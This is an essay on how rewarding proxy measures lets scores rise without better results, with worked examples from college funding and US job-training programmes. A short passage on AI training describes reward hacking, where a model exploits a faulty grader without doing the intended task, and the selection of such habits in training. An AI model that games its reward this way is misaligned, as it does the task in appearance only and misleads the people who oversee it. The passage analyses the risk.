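# Selection effects of rewarding proxy measures: cases from education funding and from AI training and evaluation

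## How a rewarded measure can rise without better results

A proxy measure is a quantity that someone rewards in place of a goal that is harder to measure. A state government that wants an educated workforce pays its colleges partly according to their graduation rates. A company that wants an AI model to write working software trains it on whether its code passes a set of automatic tests. Because funding or training depends on the number, the rewarded party (a school, a college, an agency, a developer, an AI model) does better when the number rises, regardless of progress toward the goal. Better work will usually raise the number. But the number can also rise without anyone learning more or building anything better, if it covers different cases or counts more of the same results as successes.

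Many of these measures are averages, and for an average one line of notation keeps the three routes apart:

M = (1/|S|) Σ c(yᵢ), summed over every case i in S

The counted group S is the set of people, tasks, attempts or model versions that enter the measure, and |S| is its size. The result for case i is yᵢ. The counting rule c converts each result to 1 (success) or 0 and determines when it is recorded. The measure M is the share of successes in S. A rewarded party can raise M by improving the results y, as the funder hoped, or by changing S or c. Selection is a change in S that alters M without altering any individual result.

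### A college with 1,000 entrants

Suppose a college admits 1,000 students a year. 600 arrive well prepared and graduate at a rate of 70%, and the other 400 graduate at 40%, so 580 students graduate, or 58%. The college could raise this rate by teaching better and lifting each group's rate by two percentage points. It could also raise it by refusing 200 of the less prepared applicants, or by persuading the state to count a short certificate as a completion and awarding one to 100 students who would otherwise have left without a credential.

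| What the college does | Entrants | Successes on record | Rate | Students with degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 580 | 58% | 580 |
| Teaches better | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 600 |
| Refuses 200 applicants | 800 | 500 | 62.5% | 500 |
| Adds 100 certificates | 1,000 | 680 | 68% | 580 |

Better teaching is the only change here that adds graduates, and it moves the rate least.

A college raises its graduation rate when it turns away students whose chance of graduating is below its average. If it has N students with an average rate M and turns away k students whose own rate is p, its rate rises by k(M − p)/(N − k). In the example, that is 200 × 18/800, or 4.5 points. To gain as much through teaching, the college would need 45 more graduates from the same 1,000 entrants. Turning students away would on average change nothing if every applicant had the same chance of graduating, or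 if the admissions office could not tell who was more likely to graduate.

The 80 graduates missing from this college are not necessarily missing from the country, since some of the refused students will enrol elsewhere and finish. The other 120 of the 200 would have left without a degree, perhaps with debts, and whether refusal hurt them depends on what they did instead. The college's effect on the students it keeps is also uncertain, because a well-prepared entrant might have done nearly as well anywhere. Cream-skimming means enrolling people who will score well on the measure instead of those who would gain most. The gain is the difference between a person's outcome with the programme and the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened to the same person without it. A funder could in principle pay for that gain, but nobody observes it directly.

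An investigator with the college's records can often detect selection by applying each group's new graduation rate to the old mix of 600 better prepared and 400 less prepared students. For the college that refused 200 applicants, this adjusted rate is still 58%, because the two groups' rates are still 70% and 40%. The check fails when the college knows more about applicants than the records show. For example, the 400 less prepared students might be 200 with a 50% chance of graduating and 200 with a 30% chance, and an interviewer might be able to tell them apart. If the college refuses the weaker 200, its overall rate rises to 65% (520 of 800), and the rate for less prepared students rises from 40% to 50%. The adjusted rate then rises four points to 62%, which looks like better teaching even though no student has learned more.

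The effect of a changed counting rule is easier to remove, provided someone kept the detailed results, because analysts can apply the old rule to the new cohort. The certificate may well be worth something to the person who holds it, but the 68% and 58% figures are not comparable because they were calculated under different rules.

### Paying for the rate or for the number

The Education Trust's *Re-Imagining Outcomes-Based Funding* (2021) reports that more than 30 American states have adopted formulas that pay colleges partly on the number or the proportion of students who earn a degree. Pew Charitable Trusts' *More States Start Funding Colleges Based on Outcomes* (2016) reports that critics worried such formulas would push colleges to become more selective. The arithmetic above shows at least that paying for the proportion gives colleges this incentive, but a different calculation applies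 when the state pays for the number.

The number of graduates is the sum without the division, Σ c(yᵢ). If the college is paid $5,000 per graduate, a figure chosen only for the example, refusing 200 less prepared applicants would now lose the college 80 graduates and $400,000. Teaching that raises the graduation rate by two percentage points would earn it $100,000. A student with a 40% chance of graduating lowers the rate but adds 0.4 to the expected number of graduates, so the college has a reason to admit her.

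That holds only while the college has room. If it has 1,000 places and a queue of well-prepared applicants, it can give them the 200 places and have 640 graduates instead of 580. The swap earns $300,000, three times what the better teaching earned. If every college in the state tries this, they compete for the same well-prepared applicants, and much of each college's gain comes at the expense of the others.

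Paying a college for its total number of graduates removes the reward for leaving a seat empty, but teaching costs still give it a reason to prefer some students over others. A student with chance p of graduating brings in an expected p × $5,000 on top of tuition and any other income. If teaching her costs more than all of this income, for example because she needs tutoring, a college that watches its budget will still prefer not to enroll her.

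It also does not protect the counting rule. The 100 certificates would bring in $500,000 under this formula, more than anything else the college could do in the example.

So paying for totals weakens the incentive to select, by an amount that depends on each college's spare places and costs. The Conversation's *Fewer poor students are being enrolled in state universities. Here's why* reports evidence that performance funding based on measures such as the number of completed courses or graduates may be reducing access for low-income students at public colleges. This evidence is compatible with the swap just described.

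### Campbell, Goodhart, and the teacher with two tasks

Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell put forward in the 1970s, is that the more officials rely on a public statistic to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. Some of his examples are clear cases of selection. Police departments under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved, failed to record some complaints or recorded them only after solving the crime. Employment office staff who were rated by the number of people they placed in work concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help. This cream-skimming occurred even though the rating was a total, presumably because interviewers have limited hours, just as colleges have limited places.

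Campbell also passed on rumours about programmes that gave disadvantaged children extra teaching and were judged by the gain between a first test and a second. Some were said to take only the lowest scorers on the first test. A child who does unusually badly on one day tends to score closer to his or her own average on the next, so such a group shows a gain even if the teaching does nothing. This measure therefore favoured enrolling the weakest scorers, though a different formula could favour the strongest.

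Campbell himself described his evidence as mostly anecdotal. Under his law, the more a measure is used, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, but the law doesn't specify how much. Nobody can use it to predict whether people will respond by changing who is counted, changing how results are counted or making an honest effort to improve, or whether the distortion will outweigh the improvement.

Goodhart's law started as a joke about the money supply. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, estimated how much money people in Britain held at given incomes and interest rates, and found the relationship fairly stable. The Bank used his work as one argument for replacing its direct limits on bank lending with a reliance on interest rates. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money, a total that includes interest-bearing deposits. Goodhart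 (1997), in *Whither Now?*, attributed much of this to the banks, which were now free to compete for deposits and offered such good rates that some borrowers could arguably profit by redepositing the money they borrowed. A pound borrowed and redeposited in this way adds to broad money although nobody has bought anything with it. The relationship for a narrower definition of money held up. In other countries, too, the relationship almost always broke down worst for the definition the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

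Goodhart turned this observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, writing that once a government relies on a statistical regularity for control, the regularity will collapse. Most people know a shorter, broader version, which Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) give in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". McIntyre (2000) credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with this restatement.

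Applied to the college, Goodhart's law implies that even if graduation rates tracked good teaching well when no money depended on them, that is poor evidence that they will still do so once funding depends on them. Selection is one way the link can break, but the law covers any other way equally well and doesn't distinguish between them.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, took up a narrower problem and solved it exactly. An employer pays a worker who divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. Their running illustration is a teacher. Effort t₁ goes into basic skills, which a test measures with some random error. Effort t₂ goes into curiosity and higher-order thinking, which no test captures. The teacher receives a fixed wage plus a bonus α for each point on the test. If the teacher puts some effort into both tasks,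 the best bonus for the employer is

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the value of a little more of each kind of teaching. The C terms describe the teacher's cost of effort. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how fast the cost of one more unit of a task rises as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how fast that cost rises as the teacher does more of the other task. The denominator lowers the bonus when the test is noisy (σ²) and the teacher dislikes risk (r).

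Each extra unit of basic teaching displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of the other kind, so the bonus should reflect the numerator, which is the value of the basic teaching minus the value of what it displaces. If the two kinds of teaching are worth the same and each unit of basic teaching displaces 0.8 units of the other, the best bonus is a fifth of what it would be with no displacement, even with a perfectly accurate test. If doing more of one kind makes the other easier (C₁₂ below zero), the bonus should be larger.

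Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that the best bonus can be zero. In their example, a homeowner hires a building contractor who will do some work without a bonus, but the job is worthless to the homeowner without some attention to detail, which can't be measured. If the homeowner rewards a measurable part of the job, such as finishing on time, the contractor will put all their effort into that part. A fixed wage is therefore best, even if the contractor does not mind risk. The result depends on people doing some decent work without a bonus, which seems a reasonable assumption for teachers and builders but may not hold for everyone.

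The worker in the model divides effort among given tasks, so the model does not yet cover selection, such as a teacher choosing which pupils sit the test. The theorem is about which results the worker produces, so it concerns the y side of the formula. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for activities that move the measure without serving the employer, such as manipulating accounting figures, and they remark in a footnote that the best bonus then balances this waste against the real work the bonus encourages. One could treat a college's screening of applicants as such an activity. The advice would then be to pay a smaller bonus, which is sensible enough, but it leaves open which applicants are turned away and how many.

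### Selection by the rewarded party, and selection of it

When a college refuses weak applicants, this is selection by the rewarded party, and someone at the college has to decide to do it. The funder can also select, by keeping the colleges that score well and dropping the others. This selection of the rewarded party can distort a measure even if no college tries to distort it.

In a hypothetical system of ten colleges, all teach equally well, and at each one well-prepared students graduate at 70% and the others at 40%. Five colleges have the original intake of 600 well-prepared and 400 less prepared students. The other five, for reasons of geography or history, take 600 and 200. The first five have a graduation rate of 58%, the second five 62.5%, and the whole system 60% (5,400 graduates out of 9,000 students). The state then closes the five colleges with the lower rate and replaces them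 with copies of the other five. The system's rate rises to 62.5%, although no college has changed its admissions or teaching. There are now 1,000 fewer places for less prepared students and 400 fewer graduates.

Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, simulated this process on a computer. In each round, competitors first adjust their effort according to their rank on the proxy. Then some of the low scorers, chosen at random, drop out and are replaced by offspring of the high scorers, which inherit their parents' way of working with small variations. The model separates deliberate gaming from the slower drift caused by this selection. It also includes the benefits of competition, which can increase effort and identify talent. Corruption in the simulation settles at a level that depends on how much information the proxy gives about the goal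 and how strongly competitors care about the goal itself. These results come from a model, and Braganza concedes that evidence from any one real system is hard to interpret on its own.

Much AI training is more naturally described as selection of the rewarded party. In reinforcement learning, a grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, gives a model's behaviour a numerical reward, and training makes whatever produced a high reward more likely. If the grader passes some faulty answers, training will also strengthen the habits behind them. This can lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting the grader without doing the intended task. Reward hacking can begin without any plan to cheat. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* states the general principle that we should expect AI systems to have the cognitive patterns whose behaviour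 causes those patterns to be selected.

A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, cautions that the model leaves out how reflection and deliberation may affect an AI system's motivations, and that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to very different outcomes in use, depending on what motivated it. A system that can reason about its grader may also start making some choices itself, at which point the two kinds of selection overlap.

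A measure can be written as the goal plus a discrepancy, and the harm from keeping the top scorers depends on how much each contributes to the extreme scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises the mathematical results in terms of tails, that is, how common extreme values are. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme discrepancies, choosing high scorers remains useful, which the literature calls "benign" Goodhart. As extreme discrepancies become relatively more common, the link between measure and goal among the top scorers fades to nothing (the "weak" form), and eventually the goal gets worse the harder one selects (the "strong" form). For the colleges, the result depends largely on whether teaching varies more than intake does. If a few colleges teach outstandingly well and intakes are much alike, the colleges at the top of the table will mostly be good ones.

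Earlier proofs assumed that the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is independent of the goal. This is doubtful for colleges, since good teaching may attract well-prepared applicants. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption. They find that dependence between the goal and the discrepancy does not change the nature of the effect when extremes are rare in both. They also construct an example, with extremes rare in the goal but common in the discrepancy, in which the measure is over-optimized.

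## Job training in the United States: who was enrolled and when they were counted

American job training for poor people is one of the few cases in which researchers can compare a rewarded measure with the gain it was meant to represent, because the government ran a large randomised experiment while it was paying bonuses based on that measure. The programme, set up by the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, funded more than 620 local training centres. The centres were largely free to decide whom to admit and what to offer, from classroom courses for future nursing assistants or security guards to help with writing a résumé.

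The act directed the Department of Labor to measure each centre's "return on investment in human capital", meaning how much its training added to people's skills, and so to their earnings, for the money spent. To do this, the department would have had to know what trainees would have earned without the programme. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) reports that an experiment to find this out covered only 16 centres, took seven years and by one estimate cost over $21 million. The department settled for results that centres could report every year. In 1987 its measures for adults were the share of trainees who had a job on the day the centre closed their case (with a separate figure for welfare recipients), the average wage of those who had a job, and the centre's spending per trainee who had a job.

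*The JTPA Incentive System* (Courty and Marschke, 2011) collects the bonus rules of the 16 states that took part in the experiment. The act required each state to set aside about 7% of its training money for incentives. In 1987 the average bonus was about 7% of a centre's budget, and the largest was 57%. Centres could spend up to 30% of a bonus on staff pay, but in a survey of 30 centres only three administrators said they did so. The money was also attractive because it paid for more training and because mayors liked to present the awards as proof that they were fighting poverty.

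The measures were averages over the people who left, so a centre had the same incentive as a college paid for its graduation rate. To maximise these averages alone, it would enrol only its most promising applicant and leave the rest of its budget unspent. Mississippi seems to have taken this risk seriously, since it reserved part of its award money for centres that spent at least 85% of their budgets. The cost measure created an opposing incentive, because a centre that spent its whole budget could lower its cost per employed leaver by training more people.

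A trainee who started and finished training in the same job also counted as a success. Of 6,500 adults in the experiment, between a quarter and a third had a job when they started training.

### A separate target for each centre

To win a bonus a centre had to beat its targets, and the department adjusted these for local conditions. For most measures it started from the 25th percentile of centres' results over the previous two years, a level that about three quarters of centres would exceed. It then used a regression to estimate how results varied with local unemployment, population density and the mix of trainees, and moved each centre's target accordingly:

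target = starting point + Σ βₘ(xₘ − x̄ₘ)

Here xₘ is the centre's value for factor m, x̄ₘ is the national average, and βₘ is the estimated effect of that factor on the measure. For the percentage of trainees on welfare, β was −0.276 in 1987. If 35% of a centre's trainees were on welfare, against 29.8% nationally, its employment target dropped by 5.2 × 0.276, or 1.4 points. In the worked example that Courty and Marschke give, all the adjustments together lower the target from 62.4% to 56.6%. (The eight factors in their worksheet add up to only 3.8 of those 5.8 points, so it probably leaves some out.)

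This adjustment removes part of the reward for cream-skimming. A centre is no worse off if it replaces another trainee with a welfare recipient whose chance of having a job at exit is 27.6 percentage points lower. If the gap is smaller, the centre is better off. But the department left trainees' employment histories out of the model, partly to spare centres the expense of collecting them. A centre could therefore still gain by picking the welfare recipients who had worked most recently, just as the college's interviewer could pick the stronger applicants within a group.

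In 1988, nine of the 16 states also paid training centres directly for enrolling people from groups that struggled to find work, such as high school dropouts and older workers. Most of the money still depended on the federal measures.

Courty, Kim and Marschke (2011), in *Curbing cream-skimming*, used changes in each group's "shadow price" to test whether caseworkers responded to incentives of this kind. The shadow price is the implicit reward to a centre for enrolling one more member of the group. When this reward rose, caseworkers enrolled more people from the group, and the additional trainees performed worse than the group's existing ones, as one would expect if caseworkers had been enrolling the strongest members of each group first. The result also suggests that enrolment rewards can limit cream-skimming between groups while still allowing it within them. Because the changes in reward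 came from outside the centres, a coincidental change in who applied is a less likely explanation than it would be in a simple comparison of centres.

### Who applied and who was chosen

Comparing trainees with everyone who qualified for training gives only weak evidence about caseworkers' choices, because many people who qualified had never heard of the programme and others did not want it. In a chapter of *The Performance of Performance Standards* (2011), edited by Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, Heckman and Smith divide enrolment into stages: eligibility, awareness of the programme, application and acceptance. They assume that caseworkers' discretion matters mainly at the last stage. They conclude that cream-skimming was an important feature of the programme, but that eligibility rules, lack of information and people's own choices also contributed substantially to differences in participation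 between demographic groups.

Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *A Formal Model of a Performance Incentive System*, note that some caseworkers may prefer to serve the most disadvantaged applicants, which would counter the bonus's incentive to enroll the strongest.

Cragg (1993), in *The Impact of Performance Incentives on Providing Job Training to the Poor*, used a national survey that followed young Americans through the 1980s and recorded 467 spells of training under the Job Training Partnership Act or its predecessor, the Comprehensive Employment and Training Act. The survey shows who enrolled, but it does not distinguish people who never applied from people whom a caseworker turned away.

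To get around this, Cragg compared states. Some states required centres to meet more targets than other states did before paying them a bonus. He assumed that these rules affect whom caseworkers accept but not who applies. If pressure to score well causes cream-skimming, people with more work experience should have a better chance of enrolling in the more demanding states.

His simulations point weakly in that direction. They compare two black men in their early twenties who dropped out of high school and live in a state with low unemployment. One has worked for 10% of the time since leaving school, the other for 60%. The less experienced man was 2.8 times as likely to enrol in states that demanded little, and still 2.3 times as likely in states that demanded more. The estimate behind this difference is far from statistically significant (t = 0.27).

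A second significant result concerns states with a formal procedure that let centres plead special circumstances if they narrowly missed a target. Centres in these states enrolled less experienced people, as Cragg had predicted, because a centre that can appeal risks less by enrolling them. But when he ran the same test on the years before 1982, when there were no bonuses, he found a similar pattern in the same states, so something else about those states probably explains at least part of it. He also found no significant change in the average amount of cream-skimming between the old programme and the new one.

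High unemployment had a larger effect. In Cragg's simulations, the less experienced man is almost three times as likely to enrol as the more experienced man when unemployment is 4%, but slightly less likely when it is 12%. Cragg interprets this as centres becoming more selective when they have better applicants. He concedes that experienced workers who have just lost their jobs may also be more likely to apply, and his data cannot separate the two explanations.

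Cragg then compared trainees' annual earnings before and after training. Less experienced trainees gained about $2,100 more than experienced ones, which would mean that cream-skimming reduced the total earnings gains from training. He also estimated that stronger incentives went with larger gains for otherwise similar trainees. This effect was large enough to outweigh the harm from selection, but it was not statistically significant. All these figures are hard to interpret because people's earnings tend to dip just before they enter training and would partly recover without it. People with little recent work may have gained more simply because their earnings had further to recover.

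### What cream-skimming cost

The experiment avoids this problem. In the late 1980s, 16 centres accepted applicants in the usual way, and a lottery then excluded some of them from the programme for 18 months. The two groups were otherwise alike, so the difference between their later earnings estimates the programme's effect. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, used these data to test whether the people who did well on the official measures also gained the most from the programme.

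Even an experiment can estimate only the average gain for a group, not each person's gain. Heckman and colleagues therefore sorted the adults into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, race, education, welfare receipt and recent work. They estimated each group's average gain, correcting for the fact that roughly 40% of the people offered a place never took it up. They then compared that gain with the group's average score on the official measures.

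The scores were poor predictors of gains, and no measure explained more than about 12% of the variation between groups. Among women, each extra dollar of hourly wage at exit was associated with an earnings gain about $578 smaller over the 18 months after the lottery (p = 0.06). Employment rates predicted gains somewhat better for men. A group whose employment rate at exit was ten percentage points higher gained about $254 more over the same period (p = 0.07). For women, seven of the eight estimates for the employment measures had the wrong sign.

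Some of this weak fit must come from noise in the estimated gains, many of which are smaller than their standard errors. But of six earlier studies that Heckman and colleagues review, four found a similarly weak fit and two had mixed results. The most favourable study looked at a programme that trained welfare recipients for a single occupation, home health care, where trainees and training varied much less. Another study, of the Job Corps, a youth training programme, compared centres that had ranked in the top third nationally for three years running with centres that had ranked in the bottom third. It found no systematic difference in how much the two groups helped their trainees.

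A measure that barely predicts how much people gain from training is a bad basis for a bonus, but it also limits the damage that cream-skimming can do. Suppose a centre has one place left and gives it to Ann rather than Beth because Ann is more likely to have a job at exit. The programme's total benefit changes by Ann's gain minus Beth's gain. If people who score well gain about as much as people who score badly, this difference is about zero on average, so choosing people like Ann raises the centre's score but leaves the total benefit about the same.

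Heckman and colleagues also estimated how the gain from training varied across the earnings scale. They assumed that a woman at the 60th percentile of earnings among those offered training, for example, would have been at the 60th percentile without it. The gain at each percentile is then the difference in earnings between people who were offered training and people who weren't. For women, it was zero up to the 20th percentile, where neither group had any earnings, roughly $800 over 18 months from the 20th to the 90th, and higher in the top tenth. On these figures, a centre that enrols a woman from the 80th percentile instead of one from the 30th doesn't reduce the total earnings gain, and a centre that passes over women in the bottom fifth may slightly increase it. The estimates for men are also fairly similar across percentiles, though less precise.

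This finding is about the total. The $800 now goes to a woman who would have earned more anyway, although Congress intended the programme for people "facing serious barriers to employment". That is a loss when measured against Congress's purpose.

Some groups also appear to have gained more than others. Over 18 months, the share of months worked rose by 3.4 percentage points among women on welfare and by 0.3 points among other women. Avoiding women on welfare because they tended to score worse would therefore have been a mistake. Among men, those who already had a job when they entered gained the most in earnings, so cream-skimming might have helped there. Of the study's 32 comparisons of this kind, five were significant at the 5% level, compared with the one or two expected by chance. Heckman and colleagues conclude that cream-skimming produced at most modest gains or losses, but admit that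 the evidence is noisy.

Caseworkers probably would not have chosen better without the bonuses. Heckman and colleagues cite two studies, one of an American programme for welfare recipients and one of Swiss caseworkers, in which caseworkers were bad at predicting who would benefit.

These findings do not show that the bonuses were harmless or useless overall. The lottery included only applicants whom the centres had already accepted. At the Corpus Christi centre in Texas, only about a third of applicants were accepted, and gains may have followed a different pattern among the rest. The comparison also cannot detect a general improvement in teaching. If the bonuses had led staff to work harder and so raised every trainee's gain by $100, the differences between groups would be the same.

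### The day a trainee left the books

Centres also had some control over when the department counted their trainees. Unlike a school year, training had no fixed end date. A trainee might finish one course, start another and then get help looking for work, and the centre decided when to close the case. Near the end of the predecessor programme, the department tested similar measures without attaching money to them. It found that centres were keeping some people on their books for two or three years after last contact, and those without jobs didn't count as failures until they officially left.

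The new programme therefore required centres to close the case of anyone who had received no training services for 90 days, but centres could still choose when to close a case within that period. Courty and Marschke found in the records that, on average, centres chose the dates that gave them the highest possible score. If trainees had a job on the last day of training, centres closed their cases that day, because many would soon lose the job. They kept the cases of jobless trainees open until the trainees found work or the 90 days ran out. If centres had been required to close every case on the last day of training, their employment rates would have been 20% lower on average.

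The 20% is not all distortion, because the extra jobs were real and some trainees may have needed those weeks of searching to find one. A centre that waits until a trainee finds a job before recording a result could be giving that person a fair chance.

The end of the financial year is a better test. Every centre's count restarted from zero on 1 July, and by June the centre usually had jobless trainees who had finished training but whose 90 days were not up. It could record them as failures now or carry them into the next year. The table shows the effect of this choice on three invented centres. Each has a target of 64%, has recorded 200 leavers so far and has 20 jobless trainees still to record. The state pays a fixed sum for meeting the target and nothing extra for exceeding it, as Georgia did.

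| Position in June | Rate so far | Rate if it records the 20 now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above target | 65% (130 of 200) | 59% (130 of 220) | Wait until July |
| Far above target | 80% (160 of 200) | 73% (160 of 220) | Record them now |
| Far below target | 50% (100 of 200) | 45% (100 of 220) | Record them now |

The first centre keeps its bonus only if it waits until July to count its failures. The second would still earn its bonus after counting all 20, and the third has lost its bonus anyway, so both do better to count them before July and keep them out of next year's results. In states that paid more for beating a target by more, the second centre would have to weigh a smaller bonus this year against a better start to the next.

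The records fit this logic. At the end of the year, centres far above or far below their employment target typically closed the cases of jobless trainees sooner than centres near the target did. Concern for trainees does not easily explain this pattern, because a trainee's need for more time does not depend on how close her centre is to its target.

Courty and Marschke's *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004) reports that moving failures from June to July harmed the programme's real goal. The centres that did this most had the smallest gains in earnings per trainee. Changing the date doesn't itself affect anyone's earnings, but Courty and Marschke think that watching the caseload closely enough to pick the best dates takes staff time away from training. That is plausible, but it is also possible that badly run centres both trained people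 poorly and had more need to move failures, in which case stopping the practice would have helped trainees less than the correlation suggests.

### New measures and new responses

Investigations of the programme in the late 1980s suggested that centres were favouring quick job placements over training with lasting value. Between 1988 and the early 1990s, the department replaced the exit-day measures with measures of employment and earnings over the three months after exit. This made it harder for a centre to improve its results by choosing a favourable exit day, because one good week counts for less in a three-month record.

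Early in 1994 Courty and Marschke telephoned the centres that had taken part in the experiment to ask how they had adapted. Nine of the eleven administrators who answered the question said that caseworkers now kept track of people through the three months. One centre called each person in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13, and arranged counselling and offered new placements for anyone out of work. Others paid for childcare, transport or clothing, or urged employers to be patient. The calls and the help stopped after week 13.

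Some of this probably helped people, since childcare can determine whether someone keeps a job. But a centre that stops calling in week 14 is clearly timing its calls to the measurement date. Heckman and colleagues also found, in the experimental data, that measures taken 13 weeks after exit were usually more weakly related to trainees' gains than measures taken on the day of exit.

The department introduced the cost measure to encourage efficiency, but dropped it after it came to believe that the measure discouraged longer courses. Companies that sold classroom training had also lobbied against it. Removing it strengthened the incentive to enrol few people and spend more on each, because a centre's remaining scores were all averages.

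Goodhart's law suggests that the department could not have avoided these problems by starting with a measure that closely tracked trainees' gains. One reason, according to Courty and Marschke, is that if gaming is the easiest way to raise a score and takes resources from training, the centres with the best scores may end up helping people least. They therefore think an agency has to try a measure out to learn how people will game it. In *A General Test of Gaming*, they turn this argument into a test, inferring gaming if the correlation between a measure and the true goal falls after the measure starts to count. Their data from a public-sector organisation are consistent with gaming.

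They also suggest measuring employment on a random date within a fixed window, to make timing less useful. A centre that doesn't know the date has to help people stay in work throughout.

The Workforce Investment Act, which replaced the programme in 2000, kept the local centres and most of the reliance on jobs and earnings. It extended the follow-up period to six months and added surveys of trainee and employer satisfaction, as well as a measure of the change in earnings from before the programme to after it. This last measure reduces the reward for enrolling people who already earn well, but it also rewards enrolling people whose earnings have just dipped. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the need to meet targets might still be the main factor in deciding who received services.

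The new system also put pressure on centres to improve every year. Courty, Heinrich and Marschke point out, in a chapter of the volume by Heckman and colleagues, that this gave centres a reason to start with low scores to leave room for improvement. Congress replaced the system again in 2014 with the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, which still measures employment and earnings after people leave and still uses a statistical model to adjust targets.

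## Paying American colleges for graduates

Some American states now distribute most of their public college funding according to results, whereas job training centres earned their bonuses on top of a regular budget. Tennessee started with a bonus in 1979, and other early schemes typically tied 1% or 2% of state funding to results. Since then, many states have built the payments into the ordinary grant, so a college with poor results can lose money it was counting on. *Exploring the Impact of Variations in State Performance Funding Policies* (Rosinger, Ortagus and colleagues, 2021) counts 32 states that budgeted money this way in fiscal year 2020 and 41 that have tried it at some point.

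The share of state funding that depends on results varies widely between states. Lahr, Pheatt and colleagues (2014), in *Unintended Impacts of Performance Funding on Community Colleges and Universities*, put it at 6% in Indiana, about four fifths in Ohio and 80 to 85% in Tennessee. In Texas, results now decide about 95% of the state's formula funding for community colleges, the two-year colleges that admit almost anyone with a high school diploma. Colleges also have other income, so a smaller share of their total income depends on results. Atkins (2026), in *Rewiring Community College Finance*, reports that state money made up only 26% of Texas community colleges' operating revenue in 2019, with the rest coming from tuition and local property taxes.

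States pay for degrees and certificates, for students who return for a second year or pass a certain number of courses, and for transfers from two-year to four-year colleges. Some also reward the graduation rate, which a college can raise by leaving seats empty, though that wouldn't raise its total number of graduates. Most states add an equity bonus, an extra payment for students who are harder to graduate. Of the 18 states that funded four-year universities on performance in 2018, 15 had a bonus for low-income students, 10 for racial minorities and 7 for adults. Depending on the state, a college earns the bonus for enrolling or graduating these students.

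### The Texas price list

Texas publishes a price for each outcome. These are the main rates for fiscal year 2025, from a July 2024 board paper by the Texas Higher Education Coordinating Board (2024), the state's higher education agency. A credit hour is roughly one hour of class a week for a 15-week term.

| Outcome | Standard rate | Rate in a high-demand field | Fewest credit hours |
|---|---|---|---|
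| Associate degree | $3,500 | $4,500 | about 60 |
| Certificate | $1,750 | $3,500 | 15 |
| Occupational skills award | $1,000 | $1,250 | 9 |
| Transfer to a four-year university | $3,500 | same | 15 |
| College courses taken in high school ("dual credit") | $3,500 | same | 15 |

A college earns twice as much for a degree as for a certificate, but a degree takes about four times as many credit hours as the shortest certificate. With 6,000 credit hours of teaching, a college could award 100 associate degrees and earn $350,000, or 400 short certificates and earn $700,000. In a high-demand field, it would earn $450,000 for the degrees or $1.4 million for the certificates. It would need four times as many students to award the certificates, unless some students received several.

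The state gives an outcome more weight if the student received a Pell Grant (the federal grant for low-income students), had not met the state's standard for college readiness, or was 25 or older. If all three apply, the state adds all three increases.

For each college, the state pays for either this year's outcomes or the average of the last three years, whichever is higher. This protects a college from a sudden fall in outcomes, but it also rewards bunching them into some years. A college with 1,000 outcomes every year is paid for 1,000. If it alternated between 500 and 1,500, the state would pay for 833 in the bad years and 1,500 in the good ones, an average of 1,167. Colleges have little control over when a student finishes a degree, but they may have more over when they award a certificate for courses the student has already passed.

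### Did colleges turn weaker students away?

Between August 2012 and April 2014, Lahr and colleagues at the Community College Research Center in New York interviewed 222 administrators and department heads at nine community colleges and nine universities in Indiana, Ohio and Tennessee. The unintended effect they mentioned most often was tighter admissions. Of the 68 people who mentioned it, only 27 described something that had already happened or was under way, while the other 41 described what a college might do.

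All but one of the 27 reports of actual changes came from universities, and 13 came from a single university in Indiana. Community colleges have little room to refuse anyone, although staff at one in Ohio were discussing whether to move scholarships towards students likely to finish. Universities reported asking for higher test scores and grades. Some had reduced the number of "conditional" places for applicants who fell short of the normal requirements.

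These interviews are good evidence that administrators saw the incentive and that some universities raised their admission standards while it was in force, but weaker evidence that the money was the reason. An Indiana administrator said the change suited the university's reputation, and a faculty member thought that many of the students it used to admit should have taken remedial courses elsewhere first. Either motive could have led to the same policy without performance funding.

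The effect on who enrolled is also uncertain. One interviewee said that ending conditional admissions had "dramatically reduced" the number of Black students. When Lahr and colleagues checked federal data, they found that the Black share of students at that university had risen by half a percentage point between 2010 and 2012. At the other universities the changes ranged from a fall of 1.3 points to a rise of 1 point. (A share can rise while the number falls, and the data stopped before the most recent intakes.)

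Researchers have since looked for such effects in enrolment records, mostly with a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how much colleges changed after their state adopted performance funding, then subtract the change over the same years at colleges in states that didn't. The difference is the effect of the policy, provided both groups would have changed by the same amount without it.

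Rosinger and colleagues cite research indicating that performance funding may lead colleges to tighten admissions and enrol fewer of the students they think unlikely to graduate. This research includes Umbricht, Fernandez and Ortagus's (2017) study of Indiana and Gándara and Rutherford's (2020) comparison of public four-year universities across states from 2001 to 2014.

Their own study covers public four-year universities from 1999 to 2019, using data they compiled from thousands of state documents. They separated states that tied less than 10% of funding to performance from states that tied more, and looked at enrolment of racial minorities, low-income students, adults and students whose parents had not been to college. They found no widespread decline under either kind of policy. At the most selective universities, they found some evidence of a decline among minority and low-income students,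 but only where less than 10% of funding depended on performance.

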